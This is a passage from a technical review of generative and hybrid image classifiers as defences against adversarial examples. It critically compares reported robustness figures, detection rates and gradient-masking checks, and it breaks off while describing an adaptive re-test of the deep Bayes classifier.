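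The detection rules worked well on MNIST. Under PGD with ε = 0.3, logit detection caught 92% to 99% of the successful attacks on the four generative classifiers. On CIFAR-binary with ε = 0.1, it caught only 8% to 17%, not much more than the 5% of ordinary images it rejects. For GFZ, this left about 5% of the MNIST images and about 72% of the CIFAR-binary images with a wrong label that the detector accepted. Fetaya and colleagues found the same contrast between digits and photographs with a different kind of generative model.

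Divergence detection did better on CIFAR-binary, where it caught 37% to 44% of the same attacks. But this can't count as an advantage of modelling the image, because divergence detection needs only the output probabilities and so works for any classifier. It even caught a larger share of the attacks on the discriminative classifiers (68% for the Bayesian network and 79% for DBX).

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. The new attack accounted for the random sampling of z by treating each of the ten draws as a separate classifier and summing their losses. This alone lowered GBZ's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.2 from 57.4% to 35.5%, and GBY's from 35.9% to 22.0%. A second term in the loss, with an adjustable weight, penalised changes that would trigger the detector.

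On MNIST, this set up a trade-off. With a weight of 0.1 on evading logit detection, GBZ's accuracy was 44.6% and the detector caught 69.9% of the successes. With a weight of 10, it caught only 11.5%, but the accuracy rose to 90.5%. Li and colleagues concluded that the attack could not defeat classifier and detector together. Multiplying the two rates gives a slightly less favourable picture: the share of images that were both misclassified and accepted was 14% for the plain attack, 17% with a weight of 0.1, and 22% with a weight of 1. (The paper lists identical figures for GBY at that last weight, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

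On CIFAR-binary there was hardly any trade-off. At ε = 0.1, GBY's accuracy was 29.2% and logit detection caught only 1.8% of the successful attacks, so about 70% of the images were misclassified and undetected. For GBZ the figure was about 38%. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" in the model's density, a region to which the model wrongly gives high probability, and that the pixel-by-pixel squared error in their likelihood suited natural images poorly.

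### Checks for gradient masking

If gradient masking explained the robustness, attacks that use the classifier's gradients should do worse than attacks that do not. Li and colleagues tried three attacks that do not use them. For two of these, they trained a substitute network to imitate the classifier, created adversarial examples for the substitute, and tested those examples on the classifier. They trained one substitute on the classifier's output probabilities for the training set, and the other only on labels obtained by querying the classifier. The third attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient numerically from the classifier's logits.

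The two substitute-model attacks and SPSA were much weaker than the white-box attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, GFZ kept about 8% accuracy under white-box PGD, 51% against the substitute trained on probabilities, and 62% against the one trained on labels. GBZ kept 30% under PGD and 79% under SPSA, on a sample of 1,000 images. Li and colleagues inferred that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the classifiers' robustness.

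The checks show that the gradients are useful to an attacker, but not that 40 steps of PGD made the best use of them. The paper's other results suggest that they didn't, since adding momentum and accounting for the random draws each lowered GBZ's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A weak black-box attack can't reveal this, because even a mediocre white-box attack will outperform it.

### Analysis by synthesis

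Like Kilbertus and colleagues, Schott and colleagues worried about encoders, so they used theirs only for training. They trained a separate variational autoencoder on the images of each digit. To classify an image, their method, ABS, searches each autoencoder's latent space for the point z whose decoded image best matches the input. ABS tries 8,000 random points per autoencoder, or 80,000 per image across the ten digits, then improves the best point from each autoencoder with 50 steps of gradient descent.

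The score of class y is the best value found for

ℓ_y(x) = log p(x|z) − KL( N(z, σ) ‖ N(0, 1) )

where the second term penalises values of z that are unusual for the class. Because an ordinary softmax can be confident about an image that is improbable under every class, Schott and colleagues added a small constant η to each term:

p(y|x) = ( exp(α ℓ_y) + η ) / Σ_c ( exp(α ℓ_c) + η )

The analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) classifier adds a constant, η, to each class's score. If every class explains the image badly, η dominates and the classifier gives each digit a probability close to 10%. "Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST" tests whether noise can be turned into an image that a classifier confidently calls a 1. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both accepted unrecognisable patterns, but ABS did not.

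This design also allows a partial guarantee. The likelihood is Gaussian, so log p(x|z) falls with the squared distance between x and the decoded image. An L2 change of length ε can alter that distance by at most ε, which limits how far the true class's score can fall and how far any other can rise. From these limits they calculated a radius for each test image within which the label cannot change. The average radius was 0.69. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best z for each class, which they could check only by repeating the search. Actual attacks needed larger changes, with a median of 2.3.

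They ran many attacks on each classifier and counted an image as robust only if all of them failed. One attack, designed for ABS, repeatedly moves the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. Binary ABS is a version that first turns every pixel black or white. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels.

| Classifier | Clean | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
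| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Network on black-and-white input | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained against L∞ attacks is strong in that norm and weak in the others, while ABS has the reverse pattern. This is partly due to the size of the budgets, since an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 8.4 on a digit. The deep Bayes classifiers do no better at that budget, keeping between 1.5% and 7.7% accuracy under whichever of PGD and MIM was more damaging to each. Without black-and-white conversion, none of these generative classifiers kept more than 8% accuracy at that budget, compared with 88% for adversarial training.

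Converting pixels to black or white accounts for most of Binary ABS's strength in L∞. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the midpoint. An ordinary network with the same conversion and no generative model reached 64%. Schott and colleagues pointed out that Binary ABS would have beaten adversarial training at a budget of 0.35, so the ranking of defences can depend heavily on the budget chosen.

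They acknowledged that the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and released the model for others to attack. Because the gradients were only estimates, the L2 result in the table is less certain than it would be for an ordinary network, though the calculated radius gives it some support that the deep Bayes results lack.

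### Deep CAMA

Zhang and colleagues built deep CAMA on their causal graph, with the label Y, the manipulation M and the other causes Z. Its encoder has two parts:

q(z, m|x, y) = q(m|x) q(z|x, y, m)

The model estimates m from the image alone. To classify the image, it draws one value of m, then several values of z for each class, and compares the classes as deep Bayes does.

When all the training images are unaltered, training fixes m at 0 and maximises

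E_q [ log ( p(x|y, z, m=0) p(y) p(z) / q(z|x, y, m=0) ) ]

The network q(m|x) does not appear in this formula, so the model cannot learn to recognise manipulations from clean images alone. It can learn this in two other ways, one of which uses altered images during training. The model then keeps m = 0 for the clean images and infers m for the altered ones. This requires labels showing which images are altered, but not how they were altered.

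The other way is fine-tuning at test time, on altered images without labels. Since the label is unknown, the objective adds up the evidence for all classes:

log p(x) ≥ log Σ_c exp( ELBO(x, y_c) )

Under the modularity assumption, fine-tuning changes only the networks that handle M and leaves those for Y and Z unchanged. The objective still includes some of the original training data so that the model does not forget them.

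Zhang and colleagues first tested Deep CAMA on shifted digits. An ordinary network trained on centred digits failed when they moved the digits, and adding vertically shifted digits to its training set made it worse on horizontal shifts. Without fine-tuning, Deep CAMA was only slightly better than the network on vertical shifts, and they said they did not claim superior robustness without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on test images with the same kind of shift improved it a great deal, and 1% of the shifted test set was enough. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts did not change its accuracy on horizontal ones.

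When the training set included shifted digits, deep CAMA also learned to separate the shift from the digit. With m set back to 0, it reconstructed a shifted digit in the centre of the image. This is good evidence that M can represent a simple manipulation. The accuracy comparison is harder to interpret, because the ordinary network in the main experiments had no convolutional layers, which help with shifts, and was not adapted to the test images.

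The attacks were FGSM and PGD. On MNIST, deep CAMA was much more robust than the ordinary network even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. Two discriminative models with latent variables came close to deep CAMA on vertical shifts but did much worse under PGD, much as DFX did in the deep Bayes experiments. On CIFAR-binary, deep CAMA's clean accuracy was 88.9%, against 95.6% for a convolutional network. It was again more robust, but fine-tuning added only 5 to 8 points, and nothing against PGD at ε = 0.2.

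The gains from fine-tuning do not show robustness to a white-box attack in the usual sense, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have generated the adversarial examples first and then fine-tuned the model on all of them, so the attacker never got to respond to the updated model. A real attacker might also send one image instead of a whole test set. The theory does not cover these attacks either, since it treats M as independent of the label, whereas a gradient attack computes its change from the label and the classifier's weights. Zhang and colleagues say that their design excludes such attacks and leave them to future work.

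Only one of their experiments varied the causal graph, and it used artificial data rather than images. They generated 1,000 data points from a graph they had chosen, in which the label had ten effects and five other variables also influenced those effects. They then built versions of deep CAMA in which pairs of variables had swapped roles. Swapping one pair made little difference, but swapping more made the model much less robust.

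### From digits to photographs

Small images are good for comparing designs because training takes little compute, every model reaches a reasonable clean accuracy, and differences as large as that between GFZ and DFX are easy to see. Researchers can also use them to compare a classifier's errors with human judgement, as Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did in *Controversial Stimuli*. Starting from noise, they altered an image until two classifiers confidently labelled it as different digits, so at least one had to be wrong. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones.

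Of nine MNIST classifiers, ABS predicted the ratings best. Its advantage did not come from having one network per digit, since ten separate discriminative networks did no better than a single one. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, a Joint Energy Model, which learns both to classify images and to model their distribution, did best. No classifier fully explained the human responses. Golan and colleagues set no perturbation budget, so their results concern how closely a classifier's boundaries match human perception and provide little evidence about robust accuracy. They do support the idea that modelling the images brings those boundaries closer to ours.

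However, success on digits is weak evidence of robustness on photographs. With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST but 46% on CIFAR-10. Tricks such as converting images to black and white also help on MNIST but have no counterpart for photographs. CIFAR-binary is closer to the real problem but still much easier than CIFAR-10, because the attacker has to push an image into one particular class instead of the nearest of nine.

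On the full CIFAR-10, these classifiers have low accuracy even on unaltered images. Li and colleagues reported a clean accuracy below 50% for GFZ and GFY, and Schott and colleagues got 54% in a preliminary trial of ABS. A much deeper generative network, a conditional PixelCNN++, reached 72.4%, while an ordinary network that Li and colleagues downloaded reached 93.6%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so GFZ and GFY could at best have roughly matched the adversarially trained network on attacked images, and would have been far worse on unaltered ones. Li and colleagues therefore modelled the ordinary network's features instead of pixels.

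## Hybrid classifiers on full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

A generative classifier that models pixels has to account for everything in a photograph, most of which has nothing to do with the class. Hybrid classifiers make this easier by running the image through an ordinary trained network and modelling the values from one of its inner layers, called features, either alone or together with the raw pixels. Because the network was trained to separate the classes, its features contain less irrelevant detail than the image. On the full CIFAR-10, this approach raised the clean accuracy of variational-autoencoder classifiers from below 50% to about 90%.

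### Deep Bayes on VGG16 features

Li and colleagues took their features from the ordinary VGG16 network they had downloaded, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The hybrid estimates p(y|φ(x)) instead of p(y|x), where φ(x) denotes the features of image x. Its encoder takes features as input, and in generative versions the decoder outputs a distribution over features.

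They built three of their seven structures this way: the generative GBZ and GBY, and the discriminative DBX. All the added networks were fully connected, and the latent variable z had 128 dimensions. The features came from either the ninth convolutional layer (CONV9) or the first fully connected layer (FC1), which follows all the convolutional layers. GBZ-CONV9, for example, is GBZ using CONV9 features.

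The decoder's log-probability falls with the squared distance between the features it predicts and the actual ones. Vision researchers call the distance between two images' features, ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂, a perceptual loss, and Li and colleagues cite work showing that it agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. They thought this explained why the hybrids did well. They also noted that the agreement is imperfect, so an attacker who knows the whole system might find a tiny change to a picture of a cat that gives it the features of a dog.

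The off-manifold argument now applies to a manifold in feature space, but the attacker's budget still limits changes to pixels. VGG16 determines how far a small pixel change can move the features, and it is an ordinary network that existing attacks can fool.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under white-box L∞ attacks, with the same 40 steps of size 0.01 as in the experiments on smaller sets.

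| Classifier | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | MIM, ε = 0.02 | MIM, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GBZ-FC1 | 92.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| GBY-FC1 | 93.2% | 31.2% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| DBX-FC1 | 93.5% | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GBZ-CONV9 | 91.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 43.5% | 29.1% |
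| GBY-CONV9 | 88.3% | 66.5% | 26.6% | 3.2% | 18.1% | 4.3% |
| DBX-CONV9 | 93.2% | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The choice of layer strongly affected GBZ's robustness. Under PGD at ε = 0.02, GBZ kept 6.1% accuracy on FC1 features and 38.3% on CONV9 features. The layer made almost no difference for DBX. Li and colleagues suggested that DBX-CONV9 had learned high-level features similar to those in FC1, which would bring back the weakness of the layers it had replaced.

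GBZ-CONV9 was the most robust hybrid overall, although the label does not produce the features in its graph. In GBY's graph, the label produces the features through z, but GBY-CONV9 outperformed GBZ-CONV9 only under the weakest PGD attack and had almost no accuracy left at ε = 0.05. On both full CIFAR-10 and the aeroplane and frog images, modelling the input improved robustness, with no added benefit from having the label produce the features.

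GBZ-CONV9 is much more robust than VGG16 but less robust than an adversarially trained network. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. GBZ-CONV9 kept less than 45.8% even at a smaller budget of 0.02, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 as in Li and colleagues' other experiments. However, its clean accuracy was higher, at 91.8% against 87.3%.

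GBZ-CONV9's accuracy figures under attack may also be too high. At ε = 0.2, where the attacker can change every pixel by up to a fifth of the full range, PGD reduced its accuracy to 2.3% but MIM only to 22.6%, although MIM had been the more damaging attack on GBZ for digits. MIM was therefore missing adversarial examples that exist within this limit. Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking only on MNIST and CIFAR-binary.

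Modelling features also made attacks easier to detect. On CIFAR-binary, where GBZ modelled pixels, logit detection caught 17% of the successful PGD attacks at ε = 0.05. For GBZ-CONV9 on the full CIFAR-10, it caught 97% at the same ε. But it caught only 60% at ε = 0.02 and 20% at ε = 0.01, because smaller changes leave the features looking more normal. Multiplying the error rate by the share of successful attacks that went undetected shows that 2% of images were both misclassified and accepted at ε = 0.05, 24% at ε = 0.02 and 31% at ε = 0.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can choose to use only 0.01, so the true figure at 0.05 is at least 31%.

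Divergence detection, which needs no generative model, did better at small budgets. At ε = 0.01, it left 4% of images misclassified and undetected for GBZ-CONV9 and 5% for plain VGG16. At ε = 0.05, the figure rose to about a third for VGG16 but fell to 2% for GBZ-CONV9. None of these attacks was designed to evade detection, because Li and colleagues did not repeat their detector-aware attack on the hybrids.

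### A hybrid with a causal graph

Zhao and colleagues combined VGG features with deep CAMA's causal graph, which has a variable for the attacker's change. Their work grew out of a project on the security of automated vehicles under a US Department of Transportation programme, and an early design appears in the project's final report, *Securing Deep Learning against Adversarial Attacks for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Pisu, Comert and colleagues, 2023). The preprint followed in December 2024. A year later, in the same month that the journal *Machine Learning* published the paper, the preprint was retitled *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024).

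The model takes as input both the raw image, x₁, and the features, x₂, that a pre-trained VGG network computes from it. In the 2023 design, the VGG layers stay frozen while the generative part trains. The combination is a single classifier with two stages, not several classifiers that vote, although Zhao and colleagues call it an ensemble. They included the raw image so that the model would learn to handle altered images as well as altered features.

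The graph has three causes: the label Y, the adversarial perturbation M, and all other factors Z. All three act on both inputs, and none acts on another, so the joint probability is

p(x₁, x₂, y, z, m) = p(x₁, x₂|y, z, m) p(m) p(z) p(y)

This factorisation conflicts with the paper's account of an attack. Zhao and colleagues say that a white-box attacker computes M from the label, the inputs and the network's weights. If so, M depends on Y, and p(m) and p(y) cannot be separate factors. Deep CAMA has the same gap, but Zhang and colleagues did not cover such attacks in their theory, whereas Zhao and colleagues present the graph as a model of them.

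The graph also shows the image and its features as two separate effects of the same causes. In reality the features are a fixed function of the image, x₂ = φ(x₁), so once the image is known, the label has no further influence on them:

p(x₁, x₂|y) = p(x₁|y) p(x₂|x₁)

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares them. A perfect generative model would therefore give the same labels with or without the features. The features help only because the model of the pixels is poor. Zhao and colleagues' decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each value it predicts, so for given y, z and m it treats the pixels and the features as independent evidence and adds their scores.

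### What the model learns about the perturbation

Training follows the usual recipe for a variational autoencoder. The encoder has one network for each latent variable:

q(z, m|x₁, x₂, y) = q₁(z|x₁, x₂, y, m) q₂(m|x₁, x₂, y)

and the evidence lower bound is

log p(x, y) ≥ E_q [ log ( p(x₁, x₂|y, z, m) p(m) p(z) p(y) / q(z, m|x₁, x₂, y) ) ]

Zhao and colleagues train only on unaltered images, to avoid the cost of adversarial training. For these images they set m to 0, and the objective becomes

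max E_q₁ [ log ( p(x₁, x₂|y, z, m=0) p(z) p(y) / q₁(z|x₁, x₂, y, m=0) ) ]

The network q₂, which is supposed to estimate the perturbation, has dropped out of the formula. Nothing in this objective trains it. To predict, however, the classifier does not set m to 0. For each class c it draws m from q₂, then K values of z from q₁, and computes

p(y|x) ≈ softmax over classes of log Σₖ [ p(zₖ) p(y_c) p(x₁, x₂|y_c, zₖ, m) / q₁(zₖ|x₁, x₂, y_c, m) ]

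As printed, the classifier gets its estimate of the perturbation from an untrained network. The networks that receive m are not trained to use it either. If m enters them as an ordinary input, its weights have no effect on the output during training, when m is 0, so training never adjusts them. At prediction, m would pass through weights that still have their random starting values and act as noise that varies with the image and the candidate label. The actual code may differ from the equations, but Pisu and colleagues printed the same procedure in 2023.

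Deep CAMA avoids this problem by learning from altered images. Pisu and colleagues cite the need for fine-tuning as a limit of deep CAMA and leave it out of their own design, so their model has nothing from which to learn what a perturbation does to an image. The training procedure they describe therefore does not support the preprint's claim that the generative part models "the distribution of adversarial inputs".

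The printed prediction rule also omits the factor p(m)/q₂(m|x₁, x₂, y_c), which must multiply each term to average correctly over m as well as z. Deep CAMA can leave this factor out because its encoder estimates m from the image alone and uses one value for all classes, so the factor is the same for each class and cancels. In the hybrid, q₂ also depends on the candidate label, so the factor differs between classes.

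The earlier two-class example with 3,072 pixels shows how much this could matter. Suppose M shifts all the pixels by the same amount, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Take an unaltered image from class B whose pixels average −0.05. "Class B, no shift" and "class A, shifted by −0.1" fit it equally well, but the prior makes a shift of −0.1 less likely than no shift, so the correct calculation gives class B a probability of about 85%. Without the missing factor, and with an accurate q₂, class B gets only about 53%, because each class can fit the image with its own shift and the calculation doesn't penalise unlikely shifts.

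The hybrid has good clean accuracy, which it would not have if it worked like this. So m probably has little influence on its labels, as expected if the model never learned to use m.

Two of the published settings can't be right as printed either, so anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to guess at them. The prior p(z) is given as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0, which would allow only one value of z. Perhaps the second 0 is the logarithm of the standard deviation, which would make the standard deviation 1. The stated training length is 350 iterations of 150 images each. If an iteration is one batch, that is barely one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so "iterations" probably means full passes.

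### Reported accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested a shallow version, which takes its features from a convolutional layer, and a deep version, which takes them from a later, fully connected layer. For Tiny-ImageNet they used VGG19, a network of the same kind with more layers.

| Dataset | Shallow: layers before the features | Clean accuracy | Deep: layers before the features | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
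| CIFAR-10 | 9 convolutional | 92.5% | 13 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 convolutional | 70.1% | 13 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 70.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14 convolutional | 47.3% | 16 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 69.4% |

On CIFAR-10, both versions have a clean accuracy close to the 93.6% of the VGG16 that Li and colleagues downloaded. Zhao and colleagues attribute this high accuracy to better interpretability. A simpler explanation is that both versions use features with which a VGG network had already learned to separate the classes. Deep CAMA, which has much the same graph but works on pixels, had a clean accuracy below 50% on both CIFAR sets in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

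They used FGSM and 30-step PGD attacks, with ε up to 0.2. They measured ε for PGD in L2, so one can't compare their figures directly with Li and colleagues' L∞ results. FGSM lowered the hybrid's accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was above 80% at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1. Its accuracy under PGD was lower on CIFAR-100, but still higher than that of every baseline.

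The baselines were GBZ-CONV9, GBY-CONV9, DBX-FC1, deep CAMA and plain VGG16. GBZ-CONV9 and GBY-CONV9 also resisted both attacks somewhat, but less well than the hybrid. VGG16 and DBX-FC1 fell below 20% accuracy before ε reached 0.05.

The hybrid was more robust than other generative classifiers under the attacks tested, but these results don't show how it compares with adversarial training. The preprint's conclusion claims better robustness than "SOTA adversarially trained generative classifiers", but the paper describes no adversarial training of any baseline, and Li and colleagues had trained their hybrids on clean images. The paper also includes no adversarially trained discriminative network, which is the defence the hybrid is meant to replace.

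The evidence that the hybrid trains faster is also indirect. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, but acknowledge that they did not time the alternatives. The hybrid could plausibly train faster because it needs no attack on each batch. At prediction, though, it has to evaluate every class separately, as all these generative classifiers do. With 100 classes and K samples of z, it must run the decoder 100 × K times for each image.

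### Deeper features, weaker defence

The shallow version was more robust than the deep one, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Li and colleagues' results for GBZ on CONV9 and FC1 features show the same pattern, so it holds for two generative designs.

A likely reason is that a deeper extractor leaves more of the classification to the ordinary network. An attack that fools VGG16 starts as a barely visible change to the pixels and grows through the layers until it is large enough to alter the label. If the generative part takes its input from the last few layers, the features already look like those of the wrong class, and modelling them well does not help. The change has grown less at an earlier layer, but the features there also contain more detail unrelated to the class, which brings back some of the problems of modelling pixels.

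On clean images, the shallow version was less accurate than the deep one by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-100. The gap was 22 points on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the shallow version used 14 convolutional layers there instead of 9 or 12. The shallow version resisted attack best on the CIFAR sets, but it classified fewer than half of the Tiny-ImageNet images correctly.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a suitable architecture could give both acceptable accuracy and robustness on Tiny-ImageNet. Their preprint does not test this, since it reports only clean accuracy for that dataset. According to its abstract, the journal version includes experiments on Tiny-ImageNet with different backbones (pre-trained networks used as feature extractors). Good clean accuracy with another backbone would only confirm that ordinary features separate the classes. To support the defence, the shallow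 and deep versions of each backbone would have to be tested against the same attacks.

### From the 2023 design to the preprint

The 2023 design had the same graph, training rule with m = 0 and two kinds of input, but its encoder passed the raw image through three convolutional layers to bring it into a form similar to the features. Its decoder rebuilt the image with a deconvolutional network, which reverses that process. The preprint describes only fully connected networks. It increases the encoder's hidden layers from two to four, with 500 units in each.

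The change made no visible difference here, although convolutional layers usually matter a great deal when a network has to process pixels. Pisu and colleagues had already reported about 90% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10, and 80% under PGD at ε = 0.05 and 50% at ε = 0.1. The similar results suggest that the raw image contributes little and that the classifier relies almost entirely on the features. This is weak evidence, because both papers present their results as curves and give rounded figures in the text, and their designs differ in other respects too.

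The 2023 experiments had only two baselines, VGG16 and GBZ-CONV9. The preprint added more, but GBZ-CONV9 remained the strongest competitor. Neither study used images from roads or vehicles. Pisu and colleagues described CIFAR as a lightweight way to validate the model before moving to more sophisticated datasets.

The terminology also changed between the two studies, though what they measured did not. Both treated adversarial examples as counterfactuals and measured how hard the model is to attack, based on how large a change and how many steps an attack needs. The 2023 study called this an evaluation of "model causality", and the preprint called it an evaluation of interpretability.

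### Does the causal graph matter?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that building causal graphs into generative classifiers improves interpretability, which in turn improves robustness. Testing this would require changing the graph while keeping the rest of the model the same. The preprint's only ablation (an experiment that removes or varies one part of a model) changes the depth of the extractor. No experiment removes M, rearranges the graph or leaves out the raw image.

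The comparison with GBZ-CONV9 can't fill the gap. On CIFAR-10 both models read features from the ninth convolutional layer, but they differ in almost every other way, going by the two papers' descriptions:

| | GBZ-CONV9 | Shallow hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to the generative part | features | features and raw image |
| Joint probability | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x₂\|z) | p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x₁, x₂\|y, z, m) |
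| Link from label to input | only through z | direct |
| Variable for the perturbation | none | m, fixed at 0 in training |
| Hidden layers in the encoder | 2 of 1,000 units | 4 of 500 units in each network |

Any of these differences, or the extra randomness from sampling m, might explain the hybrid's lead. Such randomness can weaken a gradient attack without making the classifier more robust. Deep CAMA already has such a graph, so comparing the hybrid with it shows the benefit of adding features and does not isolate the claimed benefit of adding the graph.

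A direct test, which would take little compute, is to fix the perturbation variable m at 0 at prediction, as in training, and repeat the same attacks on the same trained model. If accuracy stayed the same, m would have contributed nothing. If it fell, m could have either captured something about the attack or only added noise, and replacing q₂ with random values of the same size would help to distinguish the two. Without m, the model is p(y) p(z) p(x₁, x₂|y, z), an ordinary generative classifier in which the label and latent variable are independent. This is a restricted form of Li and colleagues' GFZ and GFY, neither of which they tried on VGG16 features.

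A 2020 meta-review from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised a similar objection to an earlier paper, which from its description appears to be the one on deep CAMA. It called the approach "essentially a VAE [variational autoencoder] with factorized latent variables" and criticised it for never using the causal model for a true intervention. This is a little harsh, because deep CAMA could take a shifted digit, set m back to 0 and redraw the digit in the centre. The criticism applies more strongly to the hybrid, which is trained only on unaltered images and for which Zhao and colleagues report no such reconstruction.

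Li and colleagues' comparison of GBZ-CONV9 with GBY-CONV9 is still the closest thing to a test of the causal graph on full CIFAR-10. In that comparison, making the label a cause did not help.

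## What stronger attacks show about these defences

In the experiments above, the people who built the classifier usually also chose the attacks, and high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak. In 2020, four researchers who had not helped develop deep Bayes attacked it and reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

### How gradients can mislead an attack

A gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the image. An attack such as PGD relies on this description holding over a whole step, and gradient masking can occur when it doesn't.

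Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give an extreme case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where they re-tested thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. One defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values survive, so the loss jumps from one flat stretch to another even when the input changes by less than 0.1%, and the gradient is accurate only within the current stretch. The defence's designers had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

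Rounding can also mask gradients. If the top class leads by more than about 104 in the scores that enter the softmax, the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot move from its starting point. Generative classifiers could easily have this problem, because their scores are sums of log-probabilities over hundreds or thousands of values. In one of the thirteen defences, which was not generative, the top score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. An attack that bypassed the softmax and used the underlying distances cut the defence's accuracy to under 0.5%.

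The clearest sign of gradient masking is accuracy that stays above chance at a very large perturbation budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the picture, so no classifier should do better than guessing. One defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget and 57% at 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy at 0.031 to below 20% by removing a numerically unstable step from the gradient calculation and changing the loss. They reduced it to below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each.

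A robustness evaluation is suspect if a weak attack does more damage than a strong one, for example if one step does more than many, or random noise does more than gradients. It is also suspect if the attack used only a few steps, since it may have stopped too early.

Passing such checks proves little, however. Li and colleagues' checks on deep Bayes relied partly on adversarial examples made for a substitute network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The claimed robust accuracy of GBZ, the version of deep Bayes in which a latent variable produces both image and label, was about 30% on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

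### Averaging over random draws

Because deep Bayes and the hybrids sample the latent variable z, their loss and its gradient change from one run to the next, even for the same image. An attacker needs a change that works for most draws, so the quantity to raise is the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which n draws can estimate:

∇ₓ E_r[ L_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L_rᵢ(x)

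r stands for the random draws. The technique is called expectation over transformation because its inventors first used it for classifiers that randomly transform their input.

An example shows why the number of draws matters. Suppose the true gradient at some pixel is 1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of ten draws 74%, and an average of a hundred 98%. FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the gradient's sign and move every pixel by a full step, so with one draw they push nearly half of such pixels the wrong way.

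Averaging gradients doesn't make an attack work if its objective is wrong. Another of the thirteen defences detects adversarial examples by adding noise. Its original evaluation included PGD with averaged gradients, which mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but made the image's class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class, rather than pushing the image towards any wrong label. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

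### The re-test of deep Bayes

GBZ was chosen to represent deep Bayes because Li and colleagues had found it the most robust. The tests used the original code and trained models. One model classified MNIST images from their pixels, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and the other classified CIFAR-10 images from their VGG16 features, with a budget of 8/255. Both models came with divergence detection, which rejects an image if the output probabilities are unusual for the predicted class.

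Two standard ways to strengthen the attack, more PGD steps and more draws of z, did not help. Surprisingly, random noise did. Trying a few thousand random perturbations per image reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. This was due more to the classifier's own randomness than to any sensitivity to noise. When given the same unaltered test image repeatedly, the classifier returned a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit the image until the classifier got it wrong. At a 5% failure rate, with independent draws, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of a wrong label. Drawing more values of z for each classification would fix this but make the classifier slower.

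To find an attack that did not rely on luck, Tramèr and colleagues took the score apart. For each class c, GBZ draws z from the encoder with c as the candidate label and adds up four terms:

score = −‖x − x*‖² − CE(y*, c) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y_c)

Here x* is the image that one decoder rebuilds from z, y* is the label that a second decoder reads off z, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when y* disagrees with c. They found that only the cross-entropy mattered, because the other three terms hardly differed between classes.

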